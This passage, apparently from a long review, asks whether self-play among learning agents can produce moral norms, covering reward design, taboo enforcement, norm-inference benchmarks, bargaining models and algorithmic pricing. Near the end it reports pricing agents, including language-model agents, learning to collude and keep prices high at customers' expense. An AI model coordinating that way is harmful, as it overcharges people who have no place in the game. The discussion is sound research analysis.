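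Wei and colleagues chose *a* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 for Cleanup after searching for values that worked well. In a harder version of the game, where cleaning fails half the time, both of their agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. Rewarding each agent with the average of what the two earned also gives weight to the other agent, but in all ten runs with that reward, one agent cleaned and the other benefited without cleaning.

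In all of these experiments the agents could read one another's rewards directly, which people cannot do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed that access. Each agent learns from experience to predict its own reward, then applies the prediction to what it observes others doing to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It puts these estimates into the usual formulas for altruism or inequity aversion. In one game, three of five agents must each lose 1 point of reward to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and collect 10 points each. Selfish agents never learned to pull it, while the best self-referenced agents reached the maximum total of 17.

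Self-reference gives the agents a more realistic way to learn how others are doing, but the designers still supply the agents' concern for others and choose its form. In Cleanup, altruistic agents with access to the true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion collected about 12% fewer, and each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. A utilitarian might prefer the first population and an egalitarian the second. The experiment cannot settle which of them is right, because the designers chose the kind of concern each population learned.

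### Random shares in one another's rewards

Baker avoided committing to any single social preference. In each training game, agents received random shares of one another's earnings, which we can write as a matrix *T*. Agent *i*'s reward is the sum of *T*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ over all agents *j*, including itself. With two agents, *T* might look like this:

| | Share of agent 1's earnings | Share of agent 2's earnings |
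|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 receives** | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Agent 2 receives** | 0.40 | 0.60 |

To produce *T*, the program divides the agents at random into teams, some with only one member, and sets all shares between teams to 0. Within a team, it draws each entry at random between 0 and 1, then scales each row to add up to 1.

The agents see only a blurred version of this matrix. Agent *k* observes each entry as a random draw from a normal distribution,

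*T̃*ᵢⱼᵏ ~ N(*T*ᵢⱼ, Σᵢⱼᵏ)

which is centred on the true value and has a spread that depends on Σᵢⱼᵏ. The program draws Σ separately for each agent and each relationship, between 0 and a maximum σₘₐₓ, and tells the agent how uncertain its own information is. One agent may therefore know that the other is a teammate while the other has almost no idea. An agent in the dark has good reason to watch how its partner behaves and respond in kind.

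After training, Baker tested the agents in the original selfish game, where each agent knows for certain that it will receive all of its own earnings and none of anyone else's (*T* is the identity matrix and Σ is 0). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents still cooperated with each other. They also defected more against a player who always defected than against one who always cooperated, which is evidence of reciprocity.

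Reciprocity emerged faster when the maximum uncertainty in training was higher. It never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and there was no uncertainty. This is probably because an agent that knows it has an equal share in its partner's earnings does best by always cooperating, and one that knows it has no share can defect, so neither has much to learn from what its partner does. The uncertainty also had to differ between agents, because when both received identical noisy information they learned to defect.

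This is better evidence than the guilty agents provide, because the final test involves no social preference. The training did involve one, however. In our prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 2 and its partner gains 4. If the agent's reward gives weight *w* to its partner's earnings and 1 − *w* to its own, cooperating changes its reward by 4*w* − 2(1 − *w*), or 6*w* − 2, which is positive when *w* is above one third. Two agents are teammates in half of the training games, and in three quarters of those a given agent's *w* is above one third. So in three eighths of its games, cooperating increased an agent's reward even if its partner never cooperated in return.

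Baker sampled only prosocial shares (0 or more), so the agents in training ranged from indifferent to caring, and none were spiteful. Baker noted that antisocial shares were also possible. These are negative, so an agent gains when its partner loses. Baker also reports that reputation emerged much more stably in later trials with antisocial preferences. This evidence is anecdotal and comes without figures, but it suggests that agents learn to reciprocate because their partners vary, rather than because their partners are kind. In Cleanup and Harvest, by contrast, uncertainty made no important difference, so the shared rewards probably explain most of the result.

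The same training also taught agents to form alliances against others. In a survival game with enough food for only two of the three agents, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food.

### Rewards that evolve

Designers could also let the agents' motives evolve. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) did this in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a small reward network, which converted every player's recent earnings into an additional reward. The policy network learned during play from both apples and the additional reward. The reward network changed only through artificial evolution, in which a program copied the more successful networks with small random changes.

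The result depended on whose earnings the program used to select the reward networks. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, and the program selected networks by how much that agent earned. When players met at random, the reward networks tended to evolve selfishly, and groups earned almost nothing in Cleanup. In another version, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which the program selected by the group's total earnings. It still selected policy networks by individual earnings. These agents did about as well as the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

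Nobody told the second population to care about others, and different motives evolved in the two games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, whereas Harvest seemed to need something more complicated. This is a discovery about which motives help a group in which circumstances. But Wang and colleagues chose the group's total earnings as the *fitness measure*, the quantity that determines which networks the program copies. The Utilitarian agent's reward was also the sum of everyone's earnings, so the value judgement is still present, in the fitness measure instead of the reward.

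We could evolve the fitness measure as well, but then we would need a way to choose between fitness measures. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes earlier work in which Satinder Singh and colleagues defined the best reward only relative to a given fitness function and a range of environments.

Even a reward based on biological fitness requires designers to choose a formula. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes several. One counts each surviving set of related genes once, however many agents carry it, and another counts every surviving carrier. An agent would have a reason to increase the number of its identical relatives under the second formula but not under the first.

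*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes environments that might end the regress. Agents compete for a limited resource in order to survive and copy themselves, and nobody defines a measure of fitness. The designers still build the world that determines which agents survive, but the lack of a chosen measure would make the agents more independent of them, though perhaps not of humanity in general. Natural selection also helped shape our moral feelings, so the agents might agree with us because a similar process produced both, whether or not the shared view is right.

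### Agents that learn from the task alone

At the other extreme, designers can leave morality out of the reward and see whether norms appear anyway. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, using a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some by changing speed and gains 50 by crossing first. A collision wipes out both scores and costs the vehicle 100 points and the pedestrian 150.

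One agent learned from a reward based only on this task. A second was also rewarded for raising the two players' combined expected score, keeping the outcome predictable, and avoiding situations where both players pushed ahead or both held back. The estimated probability of a collision settled at about 0.15 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. Yang and colleagues conclude that optimising for the task alone does not produce socially coordinated behaviour.

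The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Both agents began with a policy trained on human behaviour, and the researchers derived the norms from 3,456 games between people, so this was not self-play without human data. The agents also trained with partners whose policies were frozen, so no norm could develop between learners. The second agent's reward doubled the weight on collision risk, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

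The second agent also earned the highest score for itself in a tournament of ten policies. An agent that cared only about its own score would apparently have benefited from following the norms, so the first agent may have failed to learn something in its interest. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained did learn to cooperate from their own points, so a task reward seems to produce norms in some cases and not in others.

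### Whether a selfish reward is neutral

Rewarding agents only for their own points has the advantage of keeping all the social preferences described above out of the reward, but the reward is still not neutral.

The designers first have to decide what is good for an agent. In Harvest, an apple adds 1 to the agent's reward, being fined subtracts 50, and hardly anything else counts. In Baker's survival game, each moment of life adds 1 and dying subtracts 100. These numbers amount to a theory of well-being, and philosophers disagree about whether well-being is pleasure, getting what one wants, or something else. Agents rewarded only for apples could discover that friendship helps them get apples, but not that it is valuable in itself.

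*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) treats an agent's ordinary reward as a basis for prudence, which concerns what is good or bad for the agent itself. On this account, morality needs a separate reward function. If that is right, agents trained only on a selfish reward can become prudent but not moral, and their designers would have to supply the moral reward. A follower of Thomas Hobbes might reply that morality is the set of rules that prudent people would accept. But that moral theory is controversial, and anyone who starts from a selfish reward because of it has already assumed that it is true.

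The designers also have to decide how one agent's gains compare with another's. Selfish agents can learn without this comparison, because doubling all of one agent's rewards leaves its best choices unchanged. The comparison matters once somebody adds up the rewards or asks whether they are equal. Mohamed and colleagues tested a version of Cleanup in which two of the five agents earned 2 for each apple instead of 1. These two ate about as many apples as the others, so they earned about twice the reward. An egalitarian about apples would find little to object to, an egalitarian about reward would want the two agents to eat less, and a utilitarian might want them to eat more. The last two positions assume that a unit of reward is worth the same to every agent, which the behaviour of selfish agents could not confirm.

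## Values that enter through rules and punishments

Designers could keep the reward selfish and hope that agents develop a morality of their own by punishing one another. This hope is reasonable because punishment is important for maintaining norms in human groups. But agents that punish need a rule to enforce, and in the best-known experiment of this kind, the designers supplied the rule.

### Enforcing a rule and originating one

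In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only the player who has just lost out can punish a defector. *Third-party punishment* is punishment by someone the offence did not affect, such as a bystander who tells off a stranger for jumping a queue. It allows a group to enforce many more rules, because it doesn't require a victim who can retaliate, or any victim at all.

Punishment is also harder to explain, because it usually requires some sacrifice from the punisher. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, people who punish defectors provide a public good. Anyone who cooperates but never punishes gets the benefit without making the sacrifice.

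Learning to enforce a rule is different from creating one. A football referee learns to spot offside players, but she did not write the offside rule, and her skill in applying it is no evidence that the rule is good. If we want agents to give us a second opinion on ethics, we need to know where their rules came from as well as how well they enforce them.

### The poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied populations of 12 agents in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents at a time walk around a small two-dimensional world eating berries. There are 24 types, and a berry is normally worth 4 points. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent begins to get only 1 point from each berry. By then it has usually eaten many others, so it has great difficulty working out which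 one caused the drop.

Any agent can fire a punishing beam at another. In some versions of the world, certain berries are taboo, and the program changes the colour of any agent that eats one. Other agents can see this mark, but the offender cannot. A hit from the beam removes the mark, and its effect on rewards depends on whether the target was marked.

| | Agent that fires | Agent that is hit | Both together |
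|---|---|---|---|
| **Target has no mark** | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| **Target has a mark** | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The researchers compared populations with no taboo, populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and populations with that taboo plus a pointless one on a harmless berry. With no taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. Agents learned to avoid it under either set of taboos, because a punishment soon after the meal is much easier to learn from than a delayed illness. The populations with taboos eventually collected more total reward than those without, even after subtracting all the reward lost to punishment.

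Surprisingly, the pointless taboo helped. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal stages, and in the fourth, fifth and sixth, populations with both taboos earned more than those with only the useful one. The reported test statistics, from 15 populations in each condition, imply gaps of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. The gap in the sixth stage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for ten comparisons. The pointless taboo therefore seems to have sped up learning in the middle of training, but it did not give the populations a lasting lead in earnings.

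The order in which the agents learned explains why. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, because those shots only lost them points. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, and once punishment was reliable, they began to avoid taboo berries. With a second taboo, more agents break a rule early on, so the agents get more practice at punishing. That practice helps them enforce both taboos, because chasing a marked agent is the same task whatever it has eaten, whereas they have to learn to avoid each berry separately.

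The researchers checked this by placing single agents in a room with only one object. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to fire at a marked player and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

### Who made the rule

The agents started with random behaviour and learned to recognise offenders, hit them and avoid offending. The program, rather than the agents, determined what counted as an offence and marked the offenders. It also gave 35 points for each successful punishment, which turned a loss of 20 into a gain of 15. Without that reward, agents would have had no direct reason to punish anyone, and in the populations with no taboo they soon stopped firing. Köster and colleagues call the reward "hefty" and write, "We have not modeled the emergence of the rules themselves."

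The content of the rule mattered little. An agent that eats a taboo berry gains 4 points and loses 35 if another agent punishes it. If the chance of punishment is *q*, eating the berry is worthwhile only when 35*q* is less than 4, or *q* is below about 11%. The calculation does not include the poison, and the agents could not trace its effects anyway. If the researchers had put the taboo on any of the other 22 berries, the agents would presumably have learned to enforce that taboo instead.

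Even the division into useful and pointless rules involves a judgement. Köster and colleagues took the term "silly rule" from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which defines a rule as important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another agent, and silly if it does not. The taboo on poison is also silly by that definition, because berries are plentiful in this world and an agent that poisons itself harms nobody else. Köster and colleagues count it as important because it improves the life of the agent that obeys. They had therefore decided, before training began, that a society may punish people for harming only themselves, which philosophers have long disputed.

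### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the fixed list of offences. Each of their agents sees a public record of who punished whom and in what circumstances. From this record it trains a *classifier*, a network that estimates the probability Ψ that the group would punish the behaviour now in view. The agent then receives an extra reward Ω:

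- Ω = +α if it punishes when Ψ is at least 0.5
- Ω = −β if it punishes when Ψ is below 0.5
- Ω = 0 if it does not punish

In the main experiments β was twice α, so the agents had a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes, but no instructions about what that should be. Early in training they fire partly at random and partly to compete for food. If a pattern appears in this firing by chance, the classifiers learn it, and the agents then get extra reward for repeating it.

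In one of the games, 16 agents can replant berry patches as red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by choosing one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, while none prefer blue. Over 20 runs, agents with the classifier settled on a single colour more often than ordinary learners and earned more. They punished about as often as the ordinary learners, so the improvement came from how they used punishment.

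Some groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and punished those who weren't planting, their classifiers learned to approve of planting blue. The growth rule then made it hard to switch away from blue. Suppose each patch yields berries in proportion to its colour's share of the field. An agent that prefers red gets 1 from an all-blue field and 2 from an all-red one. In between, when a share *s* of the field is red, it gets 2*s*² + (1 − *s*)², which stays below 1 until red covers two thirds of the field. An agent that began replanting in red would lose berries for a long time, and others would probably punish it too.

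So a group can enforce a rule that none of its members would have chosen. In the blue groups, the agents kept the rule only because they punished one another for breaking it. This matters for constructivism, since a constructivist might hope to treat a population's shared rule as something the agents had agreed to.

The designers also influenced which norms could arise. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted and turned grey after the agent ate, which made free-riders easy to identify. Vinitsky and colleagues note that their classifier can only learn norms about behaviour with a visible cue, so a norm against breaking promises, for example, could not have appeared.

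They also stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. Every agent had the same motive to punish, whereas human societies differ substantially in their rules about how to punish, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026).

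This is still a step towards independence, because the population, not a programmer, chose the colour. But the choice depended largely on accidents early in training, which have nothing to do with what is right.

### Inferring an unfamiliar rule

More recent work has tested whether an agent can join an established community and work out its rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place where the other agents follow a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape the queue should take. For 200 steps the newcomer can watch and act, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks the rule. It then has to complete new errands without breaking the rule.

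| Newcomer | Errands completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Two agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning | 8.0% and 12.7% |
| Best human performance | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol can apparently follow the rules once it has them, so most of the difficulty lies in inferring them. The language models learned mainly from being punished themselves and very little from watching others behave well. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol treated moving close to members of other social groups as forbidden. It observed other agents make 173 such moves without penalty, but revised this rule only after it was penalized itself. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on some of the rules, which raised its success on unfamiliar ones from 0% to only 13.7%.

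In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a different failure. They had language models join a group that shared its reasoning only with those who followed a hidden convention, such as including a particular symbol. Individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the real rule. They kept copying the habits under a 200-word limit, even though this left fewer words for everything else, whereas young children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback.

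The problem may be less severe for stronger models or easier rules. When Li and colleagues added an irrelevant habit to eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, the model never treated the habit as the rule, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight.

The agents trained from scratch are the most like the self-play agents discussed so far, and they did badly despite a million steps of training on each rule. Their results are a reason to doubt that such agents easily acquire a general grasp of norms, although they faced scripted partners rather than other learners.

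Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of morality. Both groups of researchers chose arbitrary rules so that newcomers could succeed only by discovering what the community enforces. An agent with this skill would learn the customs of a slave-owning town as readily as those of an abolitionist one.

### Why punishment can stabilise almost anything

The general result is older than these experiments. It appears in the title of Boyd and Richerson (1992), *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. A simplified version of the reasoning needs only three quantities. Suppose that a rule costs each member *c* to follow and *k* to enforce, and that the group imposes a penalty *p* on anyone who breaks the rule or fails to punish those who do. Following and enforcing the rule is then the better choice whenever

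*p* > *c* + *k*

The rule's benefit, if any, does not appear in this condition. Boyd and Richerson's examples of norms include both being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.

Penalizing members who fail to punish is also a way to avoid the problem that Henrich and Boyd describe, because a member who leaves the punishing to others is then penalized too. Köster and colleagues left such penalties out of their model and rewarded the punishers instead.

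Human groups enforce rules with no obvious function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers, smoke them over a grill, and keep the arrows warm. The one man who makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialize with the rest of the village. These practices have considerable religious meaning for the Awá, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such rules "silly" only because they have no direct material effect.

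The fact that agents enforce a rule is therefore not evidence that the rule is right. The same learning process, with the same rewards, led agents to punish eating a poisonous berry and eating a harmless one. An observer who saw only the marks and punishments could not have told which taboo was useful, but the researchers knew which berry was poisonous because they had written the program. They also had to assume that poisoning is bad for an agent, which is plausible, but they did not learn it from the agents' behaviour.

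The same caution applies to rules we like. If a self-play population came to punish hoarding, that would not by itself support our view that hoarding is wrong. The agents would avoid hoarding because they had learned to expect punishment, and that expectation could equally have sustained a rule against sharing.

### Competition between groups

A defender of self-play could reply that rules must also survive competition between groups. Groups with useful rules should prosper, while groups with harmful rules should shrink or copy their neighbours. If so, long survival under competition is evidence that a rule is useful, while enforcement alone is not.

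Some evidence supports this. The populations with a taboo on poison earned more than those without one, so a contest based on earnings would have favoured them.

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, went further and let the rules themselves evolve. In their model, some roles are necessary to the group but bring low payoffs. A table sets how much an agent in each role rewards or punishes agents in every other role. The program starts with a random table, makes small changes, and keeps a change if it raises the group's average payoff, less a penalty for complicated rules. The evolved rules, which the researchers did not write, made agents reward others for doing necessary work they would not otherwise have chosen.

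However, Yaman and colleagues modelled only one group. They interpret the process as competition between groups, but their program kept whatever raised a score they had chosen, much like the evolved rewards in the previous section. Their agents also could not choose whether to punish. In a real population, members who avoided the burden of punishing might do better than those who took it on, which could undermine a useful rule before its group had time to benefit.

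Competition may also favour pointless rules, which is a further difficulty for the reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents in which 60% would punish a violation. In an interaction under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing, but everyone still sees whether the bystander was willing to punish. Silly rules therefore let agents learn how likely their group's members are to punish violations without risking a loss.

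The researchers then made the agents much less certain about the share of punishers, without changing the true share. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules and signalling a willingness to punish only slightly reduced an agent's payoff, about three quarters of the groups survived to the end of the simulation, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members. If groups like these competed, the ones with many silly rules that barely reduced members' payoffs would probably win.

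In the simulations, groups quickly collapsed when 90% of interactions were silly and each signal lowered an agent's payoff by 0.02. Only one interaction in ten is important, so agents signal ten times for each important interaction, which lowers their payoff by 0.2. A victim's expected gain from an important interaction is also 0.2, from a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1, so membership is hardly worth having.

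Competition between groups can therefore remove rules that do ruinous harm to the groups that hold them, and a rule's survival is some evidence that its group can survive under it. But it is weak evidence that the rule does any good. Köster and colleagues did not model competition between groups, but they suggest that it would act on the general practice of punishing whatever the group forbids, rather than on individual norms. A group could then succeed because it enforces rules well, and keep its pointless rules along with the useful ones.

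A rule that clearly helps its group may still be wrong. Yaman and colleagues mention that a norm encouraging farmers to become soldiers could be vital in a hostile environment. A norm of raiding weaker neighbours might also help a group to grow, and the neighbours' losses would not count against the norm. If the contest measured the welfare of everyone affected, including the neighbours, it would exclude the raiders, but only because the designers had already decided whose welfare matters.

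## Values that enter through the choice of game and players

When designers choose who takes part in a game, they also choose whose interests can influence what the agents learn. They set how often the players meet, how equal they are and what they can do to one another, and any of these can change which norm a population reaches. The clearest example is a game about dividing a cake, where some populations may not arrive at equal sharing, even though it first looks like something they would all discover.

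### Dividing a cake

Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to the whole cake or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Any two demands that exactly use up the cake are an equilibrium, including 90% for one player and 10% for the other. Yet *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that people who play the game in experiments always split the cake equally.

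The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an evolutionary explanation in his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*. In a very large population, modest players always demand a third of the cake, fair players half, and greedy players two thirds. They meet in random pairs. If *m* is the modest fraction of the population and *g* the greedy fraction, the average payoffs are:

- 1/3 for a modest player, whose demand is compatible with any other
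- ½(1 − *g*) for a fair player, who gets nothing from a greedy partner
- ⅔*m* for a greedy player, who gets something only from a modest partner

A rule called the *replicator dynamics* determines how the fractions change from one generation to the next:

new fraction = old fraction × (strategy's average payoff ÷ population's average payoff)

Strategies that do better than average therefore spread. The rule comes from biology, where payoffs stand for offspring, but it can also describe people who copy successful strategies. Skyrms notes in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that economists have derived the rule as a limiting case of reinforcement learning, which makes it relevant to self-play.

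Suppose each strategy starts with a third of the population. Modest and fair players both average 0.33, and greedy players average 0.22. Greedy players become rarer, which raises fair players' average payoff above that of modest players, and eventually everyone is fair.

Now suppose the population starts 60% modest, 30% greedy and 10% fair. Greedy players average 0.40 of a cake, fair players 0.35 and modest players 0.33, so after one generation greedy players make up 34%. Once greedy players exceed a third of the population, fair players earn less than modest ones and gradually die out. The population settles at half modest and half greedy. Everyone then averages a third of a cake, and a third of all the cake goes to waste.

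Alexander and Skyrms ran a finer version, in which players divide ten dimes, from 100,000 random starting points. Equal division took over in 62,209 runs. In another 27,469, some players ended up demanding four dimes and others six, and the remaining runs ended with wider gaps. The game favours fairness, but more than a third of the starting points led to unequal division.

### Who meets whom

Skyrms got a much stronger result by making players more likely to meet others who use the same strategy. If a strategy makes up a fraction *x* of the population, its players meet one another with probability *x* + *e*(1 − *x*) instead of *x*. When *e* is 0.2, virtually every starting point that includes some fair players leads to equal division.

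D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that Skyrms's explanation depends heavily on this assumption and that the assumption has little support. Relatives may share a strategy and also meet often, but Skyrms wanted his explanation to cover players who choose their own strategies. Such players would sort themselves differently. Fair players gain by finding one another. Modest players always get their third, so they have no reason to care whom they meet. Greedy players gain by avoiding one another, since two greedy players get nothing.

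Suppose a few fair players join a stable population of modest and greedy players. Both existing types average 0.33, so fairness can spread only if the newcomers earn more than that.

| Who seeks or avoids their own kind (*e* = 0.2) | Greedy fraction before the newcomers arrive | Fair newcomer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| All three types seek their own kind | 3/8 | 0.35 |
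| Only fair players seek their own kind | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Fair players seek their own kind, greedy players avoid theirs | 5/8 | 0.25 |

Fairness spreads only in the second row, the case Skyrms had chosen. Simulations by D'Arms and colleagues are consistent with this. The unequal outcome returned when only fair players sought each other out. When greedy players also avoided one another, the set of starting points leading to inequality grew by about 67%, and it grew by roughly another 13% when being choosy about partners lowered a player's payoff.

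In his reply, Skyrms proved that part of his result does not depend on such details. Even with random meetings, a population that starts more than 70% fair will become entirely fair under any learning rule that makes the most successful strategy grow. He also proved that small enough changes to the model with *e* at 0.2 do not change its outcome. But he called correlation structure "of the utmost importance" and accepted that larger changes in who meets whom can reverse the outcome. He also accepted that a full explanation would need independent arguments for the pattern he had assumed.

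Giving players fixed neighbours can produce such a pattern without assuming it. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played the ten-dimes game with the eight around it and then copied the most successful. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When each player got eight random partners every generation, with the same copying rule, equal division took over in only about 68% of runs.

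Every self-play experiment with more than two agents needs a procedure for matching them. In this game, changing that procedure takes fair division from likely to nearly certain, though programmers may think of it as a technical detail.

### Groups and power

Players cannot tell one another apart in either version. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) gave each agent a visible but otherwise meaningless tag, dark or light. Agents could demand 30, 50 or 70 percent of the cake. Each agent remembered what earlier partners with each tag had demanded. It usually made the demand that would have earned the most against earlier partners who shared the current partner's tag, but occasionally chose at random.

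Chance can produce a class system based on the tag. Suppose a light agent remembers 20 dark partners, of whom 16 demanded 70, three demanded 50 and one demanded 30. A dark agent remembers 20 light partners, of whom 16 demanded 30, three demanded 50 and one demanded 70.

| Demand | Light agent's expected payoff | Dark agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **30** | 30 | 30 |
| **50** | 50 × 4/20 = 10 | 50 × 19/20 = 47.5 |
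| **70** | 70 × 1/20 = 3.5 | 70 × 16/20 = 56 |

The light agent does best by demanding 30 and the dark agent by demanding 70, and each agent's demand confirms what the other expects. Demanding 50 becomes the better choice for the light agent only when more than 12 of the 20 dark partners it remembers have demanded 50 or less. In one run with 50 agents of each kind, this arrangement appeared after 225 periods, while agents with the same tag shared equally.

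Axtell and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the model reaches equality in the very long run, because random choices eventually break up any other arrangement. But this can take extremely long. Even with ten agents of each kind, escapes from a class system were too rare for them to study systematically. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, reworked the model with more elaborate agents and also found that discrimination lasts, but disagreed about how it starts, concluding that the model predicts the strengthening and long survival of existing biases rather than the emergence of classes.

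Inequality is more likely when one group has more power, which in these games usually means having more to fall back on when bargaining fails. A dark agent that gets nothing from a failed bargain should stop demanding half, and settle for 30, once more than 40% of light agents demand 70. If it gets 20 instead, it should keep demanding half until that figure passes 67%. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, describes a model she built with the philosopher Justin Bruner in which the group with more to fall back on tends to end up with the larger share for this reason. In another of her models, a larger share now gives a group more bargaining power later, and one group always ends up permanently ahead.

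Group sizes alone can have a similar effect. If 10 of 100 agents are light and pairs form at random, 91% of a light agent's partners are dark, but only 10% of a dark agent's partners are light. Light agents therefore learn how to deal with dark agents much faster than dark agents learn how to deal with them. Bruner found that this often hurts the minority, because its members quickly learn to make safe, low demands and the majority then learns to take advantage of them. But O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, notes that the details of the game can change which group benefits. When players divide ten units and the low demand is below 3, faster learning helps the minority instead. A designer who changed the permitted demands from 3, 5 and 7 to 2, 5 and 8 might therefore change which group has the advantage.

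In UC Irvine's *The Origins of Unfairness* (2021), an interview about her book of that name, O'Connor says that across a wide range of models, populations without social categories typically end up splitting resources evenly, while in those with categories one group typically ends up with more. For this unfairness to last, the categories also have to be hard to escape. In a model by Popa and colleagues that she describes, unfair division could not last when agents were free to change their tags, because everyone in the worse-off group would switch.

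Agents will probably share equally if their designer gives them no tags, but they may well discriminate if the designer gives them permanent ones.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Sometimes the people who lose out are not players in the game. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them £4 per unit. Each shop can charge £10 or £8. The 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

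| | The other charges £10 | The other charges £8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop charges £10** | £300 profit | £0 |
| **Shop charges £8** | £400 | £200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means keeping the price high. If both shops do so, together they make £200 more than if both charged £8, and their customers pay £200 more. The customers do not appear in the table, so a researcher who looked only at the shops' rewards would record a success for cooperation.

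The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that reinforcement learners can discover this kind of cooperation. Their agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, though they could not communicate and were not told to collude. According to Anagnou and Salge's *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level and answered price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the prices they settled on varied with the history of each run.

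Researchers disagree about whether the threat of a price war keeps the prices high. They usually test this by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how its rival responds. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) extends this test from shops to agents that trade in financial markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) argue that the usual pattern of responses does not identify the cause of the high prices. They stopped the agents from learning and examined their fixed policies. High prices were robust, but the punishments deterred only price cuts that no profit-seeking agent would have chosen. Other cuts would have been profitable, but the agents never tried them. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs, coordination fell by 80%, so the agents had learned to coordinate with one particular partner rather than to follow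 a general rule.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern kind of learning algorithm and got an intermediate result. In 36% of simulations, the agents had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a price cut would usually have gained an agent only hundredths of a percent. The two studies may differ partly because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined the simpler type of algorithm that Calvano and colleagues had used.

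This affects whether collusion counts as a norm, because a norm depends on how members react to violations. Collusion probably does count as one in Frick's 36%. In the other cases, the high price may be closer to a shared habit that nobody has tested, though customers still pay more.

The concern no longer applies only to agents trained from scratch. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work in which Fish and colleagues put language models into a market much like Calvano's and asked whether they, too, reason about the risk of price wars. Language models are trained on a lot of text about why price-fixing is wrong, but Calvano's agents were trained on no text and could not have learned this from profits alone.

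### Beings with no leverage

Real customers have some power over shops because they can boycott them or vote for a government that will fine them. Infants and animals have almost no power, so their position in these games is worse.

We can see this by raising what a dark agent in the cake game gets when a bargain fails. If it gets 60, it should demand 70 whatever the light agents do, because it would rather have no deal than half the cake. If it gets 100, it can take everything, and light agents have nothing to offer or withhold. A farmer is in roughly this position towards a pig. He may feed the pig well because he wants to sell it, but the pig's own interest in staying alive gives him no further reason to spare it.

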